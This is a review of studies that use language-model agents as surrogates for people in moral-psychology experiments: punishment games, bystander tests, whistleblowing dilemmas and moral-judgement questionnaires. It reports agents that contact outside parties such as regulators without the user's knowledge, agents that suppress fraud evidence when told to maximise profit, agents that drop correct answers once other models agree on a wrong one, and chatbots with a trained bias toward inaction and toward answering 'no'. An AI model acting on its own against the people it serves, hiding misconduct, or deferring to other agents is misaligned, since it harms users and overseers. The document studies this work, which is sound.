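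*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports the same pattern with 104 people and with the agents' temperature set to 0.

The wording of the game may have encouraged the agents to punish. Fehr and Fischbacher's instructions referred only to deduction points and never used the word "punish". In the ProSim prompt, the observer is a "judge" who can choose to "punish", and any split other than 15–15 is described as "not absolutely fair". An agent that acted only on this description would switch from accepting to punishing at 16–14. But Zhou and colleagues say that people received the same wording, and people still responded gradually. So the wording alone cannot explain the difference between agents and people, though the agents may have taken it more literally.

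*Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2024 and since revised, tests the widest range of models. Its human sample matches that of *Outraged AI* in size, average age and questionnaire scores, so it is almost certainly the same 1,017 people. The study again gave its agents these participants' profiles. The table shows the share of all 60 rounds in which each group punished.

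| | Punishment rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% |
| People | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2% |

Ten of the 60 rounds had an equal split. An observer who punished every unequal split and no equal one would have a rate of 50/60, or 83.3%, almost the same as Qwen3 Instruct's. The Qwen family includes both a small model that hardly ever punished and a much larger one that appears to follow this rule. Reasoning had no consistent effect either. The reasoning version of Qwen3 punished less than the ordinary one, while DeepSeek's reasoning model punished more, as it also did in Li and Shirado's test of it as an outside observer.

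GPT-5's average punishment rate was within about two percentage points of people's, but similar averages can come from different patterns of choices. An agent that punished every unequal split when doing so cost 3 points or less, and punished nothing else, would punish in 20 of the 60 rounds (33.3%). It would match the human average without weighing how unfair each split was. GPT-5's emotion reports varied much less than people's, scoring 0.20 compared with 1.08 on a measure that is zero when every report falls in the same narrow band.

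Each agent had a real participant's profile, so Lei and colleagues could have checked whether the agent made the same choices as that person. But they used the profiles only to make the agents differ and did not analyse how personality related to behaviour. One published prompt, for a participant classed as prosocial, describes a 19–11 split as "an unfair distribution", so the agent did not have to judge whether the split was fair.

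The researchers see a pattern in which models of middling ability punish too much and the most capable ones show restraint. They compared punishment rates with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, and fitted a curve that explained 51% of the variation. With only ten models, such a curve would fit at least that well about 8% of the time if ability made no difference. One of the scores also looks doubtful, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has exactly the same text-only score as GPT-5 but only about half its score on the full test.

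Punishing less often also does not necessarily make a model more like people. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest test score and punished 22 percentage points less often than people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two weakest models on the text-only test, had the punishment rate closest to that of people.

### Whether agents' beliefs change as they play

Lei and colleagues also asked whether agents become more or less committed to fairness over the 60 rounds. Their model combines a player's belief in the fairness norm, *b*, with the unfairness of the split, *E*, and the money earned so far, *R*:

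Φ = β₁*bE* + β₂*R* − *C*.

Here β₁ and β₂ are the weights on belief and earnings, and *C* is a fixed threshold. The probability of punishing is *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Φ)). After each choice the belief changes to

*b* + η(*y* − *P*),

where *y* is 1 if the player punished and 0 if not, and η sets the speed of change. If η is 0.1 and the player had a 70% chance of punishing, punishing raises the belief by 0.03 and accepting lowers it by 0.07. Players who act on the norm more than expected become more committed to it.

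The researchers compared the changing-belief account with simpler ones using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For people, a fixed dislike of inequality scored best among the main accounts. For the ten language models, the changing-belief account scored better for five and the fixed dislike scored better for the other five, so the paper's claim that language models generally update their beliefs is too strong.

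Removing the belief update is a more direct check, because the fit should get worse if beliefs changed during play. The fit did get worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and especially GPT-4.1. For the other seven models, and for people, the version with a constant belief fit slightly better. In most cases, we therefore have no reason from this experiment to think that playing 60 rounds changed how much the agent cared about fairness.

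### Whether people punish this way outside the laboratory

All these comparisons use people's choices in a game as the human baseline, and psychologists disagree about how well the game represents ordinary life. *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018) describes research by Eric Pedersen and colleagues, who doubted that economic games show a general willingness to punish on behalf of strangers.

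Pedersen's group later asked 1,294 people, in three samples from the United States and Japan, about real conflicts they had witnessed. Observers' anger and intervention depended on how much they valued the welfare of those involved, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Thingfinder's blog post *Previous economic game results have overestimated third parties’ willingness to punish transgressors* (2020). When observers did not value the victim's welfare, they punished in only 1–2% of cases.

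Punishment is unusually easy in the laboratory. The experimenter offers it as one of two choices, states the exact price and protects the punisher from revenge. Outside the laboratory, a bystander or whistleblower who confronts a wrongdoer risks retaliation. People can also walk away or tell others what happened, but the game doesn't include those options.

Remembered conflicts are also an imperfect baseline. People may forget minor incidents or describe their own part too favourably, and an argument in the street differs from a split of 30 points. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole gap between 1–2% and the 35–60% in the games.

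The low rates do not settle why people punish when they do. Researchers have long debated whether outsiders punish from moral commitment or strategic self-interest. *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice*, which came out in 2026 in the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues for moral commitment. A person could care about fairness and still decide that confronting a stranger is too dangerous.

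The right baseline for choosing a surrogate depends on the behaviour the researcher wants to predict. GPT-5's punishment rate of 33% makes it a reasonable candidate for piloting the laboratory game, provided the researcher also checks how it responds to unfairness and cost. The same rate would be a poor estimate of how often people punish on behalf of strangers in everyday conflicts. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which punished less often than people did in the game, punished several times as often as the people who recalled real conflicts and did not value the victim's welfare.

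## Helping in emergencies and reporting wrongdoing

A witness to an emergency has to notice that something is wrong, decide whether to get involved and act in time, often without knowing what anyone else will do. The observer in a punishment game only has to read a price and pick one of two options. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how witnesses respond to emergencies, mainly through the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others who could help are present. People who discover a crime or fraud also have to decide whether to act, but they have more time, and the offender may be someone they know.

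### How people respond to an emergency

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students discussed college life over headphones. One of the other voices was a recording, in which the speaker appeared to have an epileptic seizure and called for help. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought only they could hear it had helped, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 166 seconds in the last. Students also felt less responsible when they thought others could hear, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

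A victim isn't necessarily worse off with more bystanders. If *n* bystanders each help with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rates above, this gives 85%, 86% and 84% for one, two and five bystanders. The victim's chance of getting help would have stayed about the same, even though each person was much less likely to act in the largest group.

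This helps to reconcile the experiment with camera footage of street conflicts. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public aggression and violence filmed in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. That is the share of incidents in which anyone intervened, so it cannot be compared with the 31% of individuals who helped in the seizure experiment. Intervening also includes separating or calming two people without punishing anyone, so the footage is compatible with the very low punishment rates that people report from conflicts they remember.

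The same article also cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to intervene. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, adds that larger groups of bystanders were more successful at calming street violence, and that those who stepped in ran a low risk of being attacked. An agent that held back whenever others were present would therefore behave like the students in the seizure experiment but not like the people in the footage.

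### A simulated seizure

In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the seizure experiment with Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. They created 26 agents with random personalities, all playing university students, and put them in groups of two, three or six, including the victim. The agents talked in turn, and in the second round one of them had a seizure. An agent's response time does not measure its reluctance to help, so the researchers had each agent choose a sequence of six actions from a fixed set. The paper does not specify how early in the sequence an agent had to help for it to count.

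The researchers compared ordinary agents, which could plan, remember and reflect on their memories, with several other designs. Some added a model of emotion, a step for imagining how events might turn out, or a step for considering the agent's own character and how others saw it. The full framework combined components from these versions. The table shows the share of agents that took responsibility for helping.

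| | Group of 2 | Group of 3 | Group of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 62% | 31% |
| Ordinary agents | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| With emotions | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Imagining outcomes | 100% | 62% | 38% |
| Considering self-image | 92% | 85% | 77% |
| Full framework | 92% | 69% | 31% |

The ordinary agents nearly always helped, whatever the size of the group. A researcher who used them to predict human behavior would be off by about 15 percentage points on whether a victim would get any help, but by 69 points on whether a particular bystander in a group of six would act.

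The agents that imagined outcomes and those with the full framework came much closer to the human results. The human figures are too imprecise to show which of the two came closer. The largest group had only 13 students, and four of them (31%) helped in time. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%, so an agent design that produces exactly 31% can't be judged more humanlike than one that produces 38%.

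The agents' figures may be equally rough. Dong and colleagues say they ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results, but every percentage for the agents matches a whole number out of 26, such as 10 out of 26 for 38%. Averages of ten runs would rarely all fit this pattern unless the runs were almost identical, so the table may show single runs.

### Choosing the design that fits

The researchers already knew the human results when they compared their five designs. Because the designs behave very differently, one may come close to a famous result without working the way people do. A match would be much stronger evidence if the researchers had fixed the design first and then used it to predict an experiment they had not used in building it.

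Their other experiments are a partial test of this kind, and agents that imagined outcomes did not reproduce human behavior well in them. In an experiment on learned helplessness, people who had been unable to stop an unpleasant noise later failed in half of the trials to stop a noise they could control. Agents that imagined outcomes failed in at most 14% of trials in any condition. In a ball-tossing game that makes people feel excluded, these agents tended to imagine that the others would soon throw them the ball, which improved their mood.

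The full framework did better across several experiments, including a study of persuasion in which 53% of people who had already granted a small request agreed to let researchers search their homes, as did 56% of the agents. But the framework alone was not always enough. In a classic study of cognitive dissonance, people who were paid $1 to tell someone that a dull task was fun later rated the task as more enjoyable than people who were paid $20. No version of the agents reproduced this at first. The researchers then gave the agents ways to relieve the conflict and a rule that an activity is worthwhile only if it is meaningful or earns an appropriate amount of money. This rule supplied the concern for payment that the experiment depends on. With both additions, the full framework showed the human pattern, although its agents still liked the task much less than people did.

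The agents in the seizure experiment also seem to have held back for different reasons from people. Agents in larger groups tended to watch what the others did. Darley and Latané's students could not see the other listeners, so their experiment tested the effect of knowing that others were present without the influence of others' behaviour. Agents that considered their self-image and saw themselves as responsible acted whatever the group size. Among the students, measures of personality and background generally did not predict who helped.

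The simulation shows that asking Llama 3 to imagine outcomes can make it less likely to act when others are present. Dong and colleagues could learn more by making the emergency clearly dangerous and keeping the rest of the design unchanged. The bystander effect should then shrink or reverse, as it does in people. If the agents still held back in large groups, the design would have reproduced one experiment but not the broader behaviour. The seizure study is also in many textbooks, so asking the model to imagine the outcome could prompt it to recall the known result. That possibility needs separate tests.

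In another experiment, Dong and colleagues gave each group a leader who could issue orders. Group size then made no significant difference, and two-thirds of the leaders delegated the task of helping. The researchers say this validates their hypothesis that hierarchy affects responsibility, but they tested only agents, so the result is better treated as a prediction to test on people.

### Fear, embarrassment and hesitation

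People who fail to help are not necessarily indifferent. According to van Rossum (2019), Darley and Latané found that the students who did not report the seizure were, if anything, more emotional than those who did. The two psychologists thought these students felt torn about acting until the moment had passed.

Failing to help because of hesitation is difficult to reproduce in text. A person who is still hesitating when the seizure ends is counted as not helping, even without having decided against it. An agent has to produce an action when the program prompts it, and the simulated emergency pauses until it does. An agent can therefore do nothing only by choosing to, whereas a person does nothing by default, so the usual setup removes one of the main ways people end up not helping. A researcher could restore some of the pressure by making the emergency worsen with every sentence the agent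 writes before acting. This would impose a deadline but would not reproduce the distress of hearing someone choke.

Embarrassment is another cost that the agent does not bear. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, propose a mathematical model in which this cost alone produces the bystander effect. It covers ambiguous situations without physical danger, such as offering a seat on a bus to someone who may or may not be pregnant. Suppose that each person who might object to the offer does so with probability *r*. With *N* witnesses, including the one deciding, there are *N* such people, because the person being helped may also object. The chance that at least one of them disapproves is

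*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Helping brings a benefit *B*, such as pride, if nobody disapproves and a harm *H*, such as shame, if somebody does, which happens with probability *s*. The witness acts if *B*(1 − *s*) is greater than *Hs*. Experiments with money suggest that losses hurt about twice as much as equal gains please. If *H* is twice *B*, the witness acts only when *s* is below one third. At *r* = 0.12, *s* is 32% with three witnesses and 40% with four, so the typical person would offer the seat in front of three witnesses but not four.

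Ng and Clifton checked their model against a collection of 42 human studies. In this model, someone who felt no shame would have an *H* of zero and would act in front of a crowd of any size, as long as there was some chance that nobody would disapprove. The ordinary agents of Dong and colleagues behaved almost exactly this way. They may have done so because they lack embarrassment, or because developers train models to be helpful and a prompt about a seizure may elicit an offer of help. Under either explanation, the agents would help too readily in the situations where people worry most about looking foolish.

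*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) uses the term "bystander effect" in a different sense, for language models that abandon their own reasoning when other models appear to agree on a wrong answer. With two simulated reviewers agreeing on a wrong answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, fell from 100% to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give in at all. This effect is closer to conformity, because the other models actively suggest an answer and nobody needs help. The results therefore don't show whether either model would help a stranger in front of a crowd.

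### Reporting a stranger or a relative

Witnesses to a crime often have to choose between fairness, which favours reporting the offender, and loyalty, which favours protecting someone close to them. In studies of people, witnesses are more likely to report serious offences and less likely to report friends and relatives.

Two related projects tested language models on this whistleblower's dilemma. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a short workshop paper, crossed four levels of crime severity with four levels of closeness to the offender in 1,296 scenarios. It asked whether the model, the user, or people in that position would report the crime, and whether the model would advise reporting it. The models chose reporting more often when answering for themselves than when predicting what humans would do.

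Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, test six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 432 cases of fraud, burglary or assault. In the least serious fraud cases, someone pads an expense claim by $20, and in the most serious, a departmental budget by $20,000. The offender ranges from a stranger to a parent, sibling or child. Each of the 1,296 prompts combines a case with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model answers yes or no and gives a reason.

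The models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases on average, and that they would report about as often. They predicted that people would report in only about half. In one case, the witness's best friend has broken into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act. Asked what people do, it answered that they don't report, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may override the impulse to report.

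A researcher who wants to simulate human witnesses could easily measure the model's own view of what is right instead of its prediction of what people do. The model mostly gives the first when asked "Do you report it?" and the second when asked "Do people report it?" Giving the model a witness's persona falls somewhere between these two questions, and neither project tested it. Anyone using personas should therefore also ask the model to predict what the same person would do, and treat a large gap between the answers as a warning.

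Reporting rose with the severity of the crime and fell with closeness to the offender, as in people, in all six models and with all three questions. However, the sizes of these effects depended strongly on the question. Closeness made little difference to the models' answers about what was right, so a study that used the first or third question would conclude that friendship hardly protects an offender from being reported.

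Even for the prediction question, the figure of about one half is the share of cases in which the model expects most people to report, not an estimate of how many people would. A model that believed 60% of people would report in every case should answer yes every time, giving a reporting rate of 100%, while one that believed 40% would report should give a rate of zero. To get a number comparable with human data, a researcher would have to ask how many out of 100 people would report.

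Kim and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the judgements of four annotators on 80 cases. The models ranked the cases much as the annotators did, with an average correlation of 0.94, but their reporting rates differed from the annotators' by about 25 percentage points on average. The annotators had judged whether each case *should* be reported, so the comparison does not test how well the models predict what people do. The researchers acknowledge that they have no human responses to their scenarios against which to check those predictions.

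DeepSeek-V3.1's result also depends on missing answers. The model gave usable answers more than 99% of the time when asked about rightness or about people, but only 82% of the time when asked what it would do itself. Kim and colleagues attribute most unusable answers to technical failures rather than refusals. But technical failures should have affected all three questions about equally, so some of the missing answers may be cases where the model refused to say what it would do, or would not have reported the wrongdoing.

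The gap between a model's choices and its predictions is not universal either. In another test, with four versions of the open model OLMo, one version predicted that people would report in 75% of cases but chose to report in only 60% itself. Two other versions predicted that people would report in 11% and 13% of cases. The versions differed in size and in whether their developer had trained them to follow instructions or to reason at length, so at least one of these features probably affects how pessimistic a model's predictions about people are.

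### From answers to actions

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2026) tests whether agents report wrongdoing, rather than asking them whether they would. It gives them tools and an ordinary task in a setting with staged misconduct. An agent counts as a whistleblower if it tells someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, about the suspected misconduct without the user's instruction or knowledge.

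How often agents reported wrongdoing varied widely between model families, so results from one company's model are a poor guide to another's. Agents reported less when their assigned task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave them more obvious things to do instead. Adding a line to the instructions urging the agent to act morally raised reporting substantially.

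These results explain why answers to yes-or-no dilemmas might not carry over to action. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, reporting is one of two options, and the prompt describes only the crime. In a staged workplace, the agent has to find the evidence, recognise it as misconduct and think of reporting it while working on something else. Human witnesses have to do the same, so the workplace is the more realistic test. But the effect of the moral instruction shows that the researcher's wording can still determine much of the outcome. Other instructions can make agents less likely to report, and agents told to maximise a company's profit may suppress evidence of fraud to protect it.

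The same model can also act differently in the same situation. *Why did my model do that*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a model asked to improve a funding pitch for a company based in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor and target the population. Sometimes the model added its concerns to the email to investors, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it polished the pitch without mentioning the problem. A single run could have made the model look either principled or complicit. The mix of outcomes may resemble a group of employees who disagree, but repeated runs of one model do not show which kinds of people would speak up.

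These agents were also acting as AI assistants, and developers shape how an assistant should treat wrongdoing by its user. The agents' conduct matters in its own right, but it isn't an estimate of what an employee would do. An employee who reports an employer may lose income, colleagues and future references, while an agent faces no consequences after the conversation ends. A researcher could state these risks in the prompt and vary them, although most agents in the punishment games responded less to a stated cost than people did.

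### When the truth could mislead

In most whistleblowing scenarios, reporting is clearly the approved answer, which makes it hard to tell careful moral judgement from following a simple rule. *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) used a case in which honesty has a drawback. People and language models played a chief financial officer whose company has been publishing biased figures. Investors know about the bias and correct for it, so switching to unbiased reporting may mislead them for a while.

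Suppose the company always overstates its profit by $10 million. When it reports $110 million, investors subtract $10 million and get the true figure of $100 million. If the officer starts reporting the truth without investors realising it, they see $100 million and conclude that the company earned $90 million. An officer who cares about making accurate statements should change the policy, but one who cares about whether investors' beliefs are accurate has a reason to delay the change or explain it first.

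The models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than people did and gave less weight to competing considerations. They also responded more consistently to ethical guidance from the institution, and their recommendations agreed more closely with their own moral judgements. These traits would be desirable in an adviser, and people did find the models' arguments more persuasive. But a surrogate with these traits lacks some of the inconsistency that a study of financial reporting would need to capture.

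Pressure from management made the human participants more indecisive. They were only playing a role and had no superior who could dismiss them, so pressure might affect a real finance officer more. The result comes from one unusual dilemma and may not extend to ordinary fraud, where telling the truth misleads nobody. Still, a company that tested a new reporting policy on such agents could easily overestimate how firmly its staff would follow the policy when a manager objected.

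## Questionnaire answers to moral dilemmas

A questionnaire is the easiest way to compare a language model's moral judgements with people's. Researchers don't have to design a game or stage an emergency, and psychologists have already published human ratings of hundreds of moral scenarios.

In the first large comparison, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios included yelling at a server and saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. The researchers had doubted that a model could do this, and they called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral ratings may be unusually easy to predict because they depend largely on whether a scenario contains an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable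 victim.

### High correlations and wrong answers

Much of a correlation like this comes from the easy contrast between terrible acts and kind ones. Suppose average human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the scenarios, and the model typically misses each one by 0.8 points in a random direction. The correlation is then

2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.95.

If a researcher instead uses only mildly wrong acts, with human ratings that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same errors give a correlation of 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.8²), or about 0.53. The model is as accurate as before, but the scenarios are harder to tell apart. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a model that rated every act one point too harshly could still have a correlation of 1 with the human ratings.

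A few badly wrong answers among 464 also have little effect on the overall result. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. In both cases two moral considerations conflict, as they do in a dilemma. A model can therefore match people's judgments very well on a list of mostly clear-cut acts and still predict their answers to dilemmas poorly.

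Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared moral ratings of 60 situations from 940 people with those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, partly because an average over many people is rarely a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

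Newer models still have this problem. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 727 people on 144 scenarios, half of them newly written, using a scale from −4 to 4. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.97, but its root-mean-square error was one point, compared with about 0.75 for Qwen3 32B. The mean ratings of two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average. GPT-5's stated confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors, so researchers could not use it to decide which answers to check.

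The same paper answers a critique of the 2023 result. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small wording changes that altered the meaning of 30 scenarios, and found that models then agreed less with people. Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the new scenarios hardly made sense, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They found that the models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. After they accounted for how confusing people found each scenario and how much people disagreed about it, the difference fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. With only 30 pairs, however, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the reply weakens the critique without refuting it. The models did well on Dillion and colleagues' own rewordings, which people found much clearer.

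### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for systematic errors in models' responses to actual dilemmas. They compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas, and asked the models either to emulate a person or to give advice. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

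The models were more altruistic than people in the collective problems. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, which is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. They usually favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot fully explain the bias.

A second experiment, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found another bias that people did not share. Most of the models tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. A researcher can present the same choice by asking "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?"

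| Respondent | "Do you quit?" | "Do you stay?" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay | No | Yes |
| Wants to quit | Yes | No |
| Tends to answer "no" | No, so stays | No, so quits |

In the job question, staying is the altruistic option and requires no action. In problems of this kind, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. 404 Media presents the models' two rates as answers to the two wordings of the job question. That can't be right, because staying is the altruistic option under both wordings, so the rates must come from different kinds of problem.

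If those rates are accurate, the models' extra altruism in these problems may also reflect their preference for inaction, because they were no more altruistic than people when helping required action. That preference does not explain their generosity in trust and dictator games, where generous models had to give money away.

The effect of wording is clearest in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A model whose answers change by 20 points, and which chooses to stay half the time on average, would stay in 60% of runs when asked "Do you quit?" and 40% when asked "Do you stay?", so the majority choice a researcher reported would depend on which question they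 used.

### Fine-tuning as the likely source

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Meta had trained the first only to predict text, and had fine-tuned (further trained) the second to work as a chatbot. Other researchers had fine-tuned the third, Centaur, on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases.

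Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, the cause is probably chatbot training rather than fine-tuning in general. Developers reward answers that users and staff consider good behaviour in an assistant, and caution may often look like good behaviour. This evidence comes from a single model family and does not show which part of the training matters, but it suggests that researchers who want a surrogate should consider versions other than the chatbot. Centaur is not a general solution, though, as its answers in the money request game showed.

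*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how common these biases are in other models with a larger test of 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend could put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's decision, and the model must say whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. The table shows seven of the 13 models tested.

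| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues count every "no" to both versions of a dilemma as omission bias. But a model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" to both 25% of the time, so the first two columns need comparing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions of 39 dilemmas and "yes" to both versions of only one, which clearly favours inaction. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o answered "yes" to both slightly more often than "no" to both, so their inconsistency does not favour inaction. In all three model families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger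 model answered "no" to both less often.

A more serious weakness of the test is that doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that prefers the word "no" would give the same answers as one that prefers inaction. Cheung and colleagues had shown that both biases exist. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as the exception to the "no" bias, and GPT-4o also has the lowest share of double "no" answers in this test. Asking about half of the dilemmas in the form "Will you let your friend continue?" would separate the two biases.

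The rates also overstate how often models behave this way in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers chose scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. On average, the eight models in the main test gave double "no" answers to about 30% of the chosen scenarios and 17% of a random sample from the full set. No people took the test, so it cannot show which model's answers are closest to people's.

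The effect of the prompt may matter most for a study with surrogates. Asking the eight models to think step by step cut the average from 30% to 14%, partly by raising the share of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then imagine the reverse situation raised double "no" answers to 57%. A researcher could therefore make the same models look much more or less prone to inaction than people by changing how the prompt tells them to reason.

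### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Each respondent chooses which of two groups the car should spare, and the groups differ in features such as the number, age and sex of their members. Researchers summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect, the average change in a group's chance of being spared when one feature changes. If respondents spare the larger group in 80% of cases and the smaller one in 20%, the effect of group size is 0.6.

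*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models also seemed more uncompromising than people.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended the comparison to many more models and found the same broad agreement on saving humans and larger groups, though some models reversed other human preferences. The figures for versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to January 2024 show how much the strength of a preference can differ even when its direction matches.

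| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over overweight | 0.2 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.1 means that people choosing between a man and a woman would spare the woman about 55% of the time. GPT-4's effect of 0.4 corresponds to 70%. Someone who used GPT-4 to predict public reaction to a car's rules would rank the top two preferences correctly but greatly overstate how much people favor sparing women.

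The larger effects do not necessarily mean that GPT-4 is more rigid than an individual person. If 80% of people always save the larger group and 20% never do, the human effect is 0.6 even though every respondent is rigid. Repeated answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one of those people. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, collecting 500 repeated answers per question was among the worst ways to estimate human disagreement. Models' estimates were usually closer when the researchers asked directly how widely people's ratings would vary or what share of people would choose each rating.

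*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that a model's preferences changed with the language of the prompt and sometimes differed strongly from people's. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements cannot stand because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results. They found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers.

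This objection casts more doubt on small effects than on large ones. If a study shows each option first equally often, a model that simply favours the first option will score about zero on every preference, so this bias could not produce effects above 0.9. But it could easily hide or distort a preference as weak as GPT-4's −0.1 for overweight people.

### Judging in groups

People often discuss moral decisions before making them, and groups are more willing than individuals to accept harm to one person to benefit many. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion shifts agents' judgments in the same way. The study used six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model QwQ. Each agent rated an action's acceptability from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of the same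 model.

Models were more accepting of direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, when they discussed the dilemma in groups than when they answered alone. Discussion multiplied the odds of a more accepting rating by about 1.8. All six models showed the shift, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. In dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person, discussion made no significant difference.

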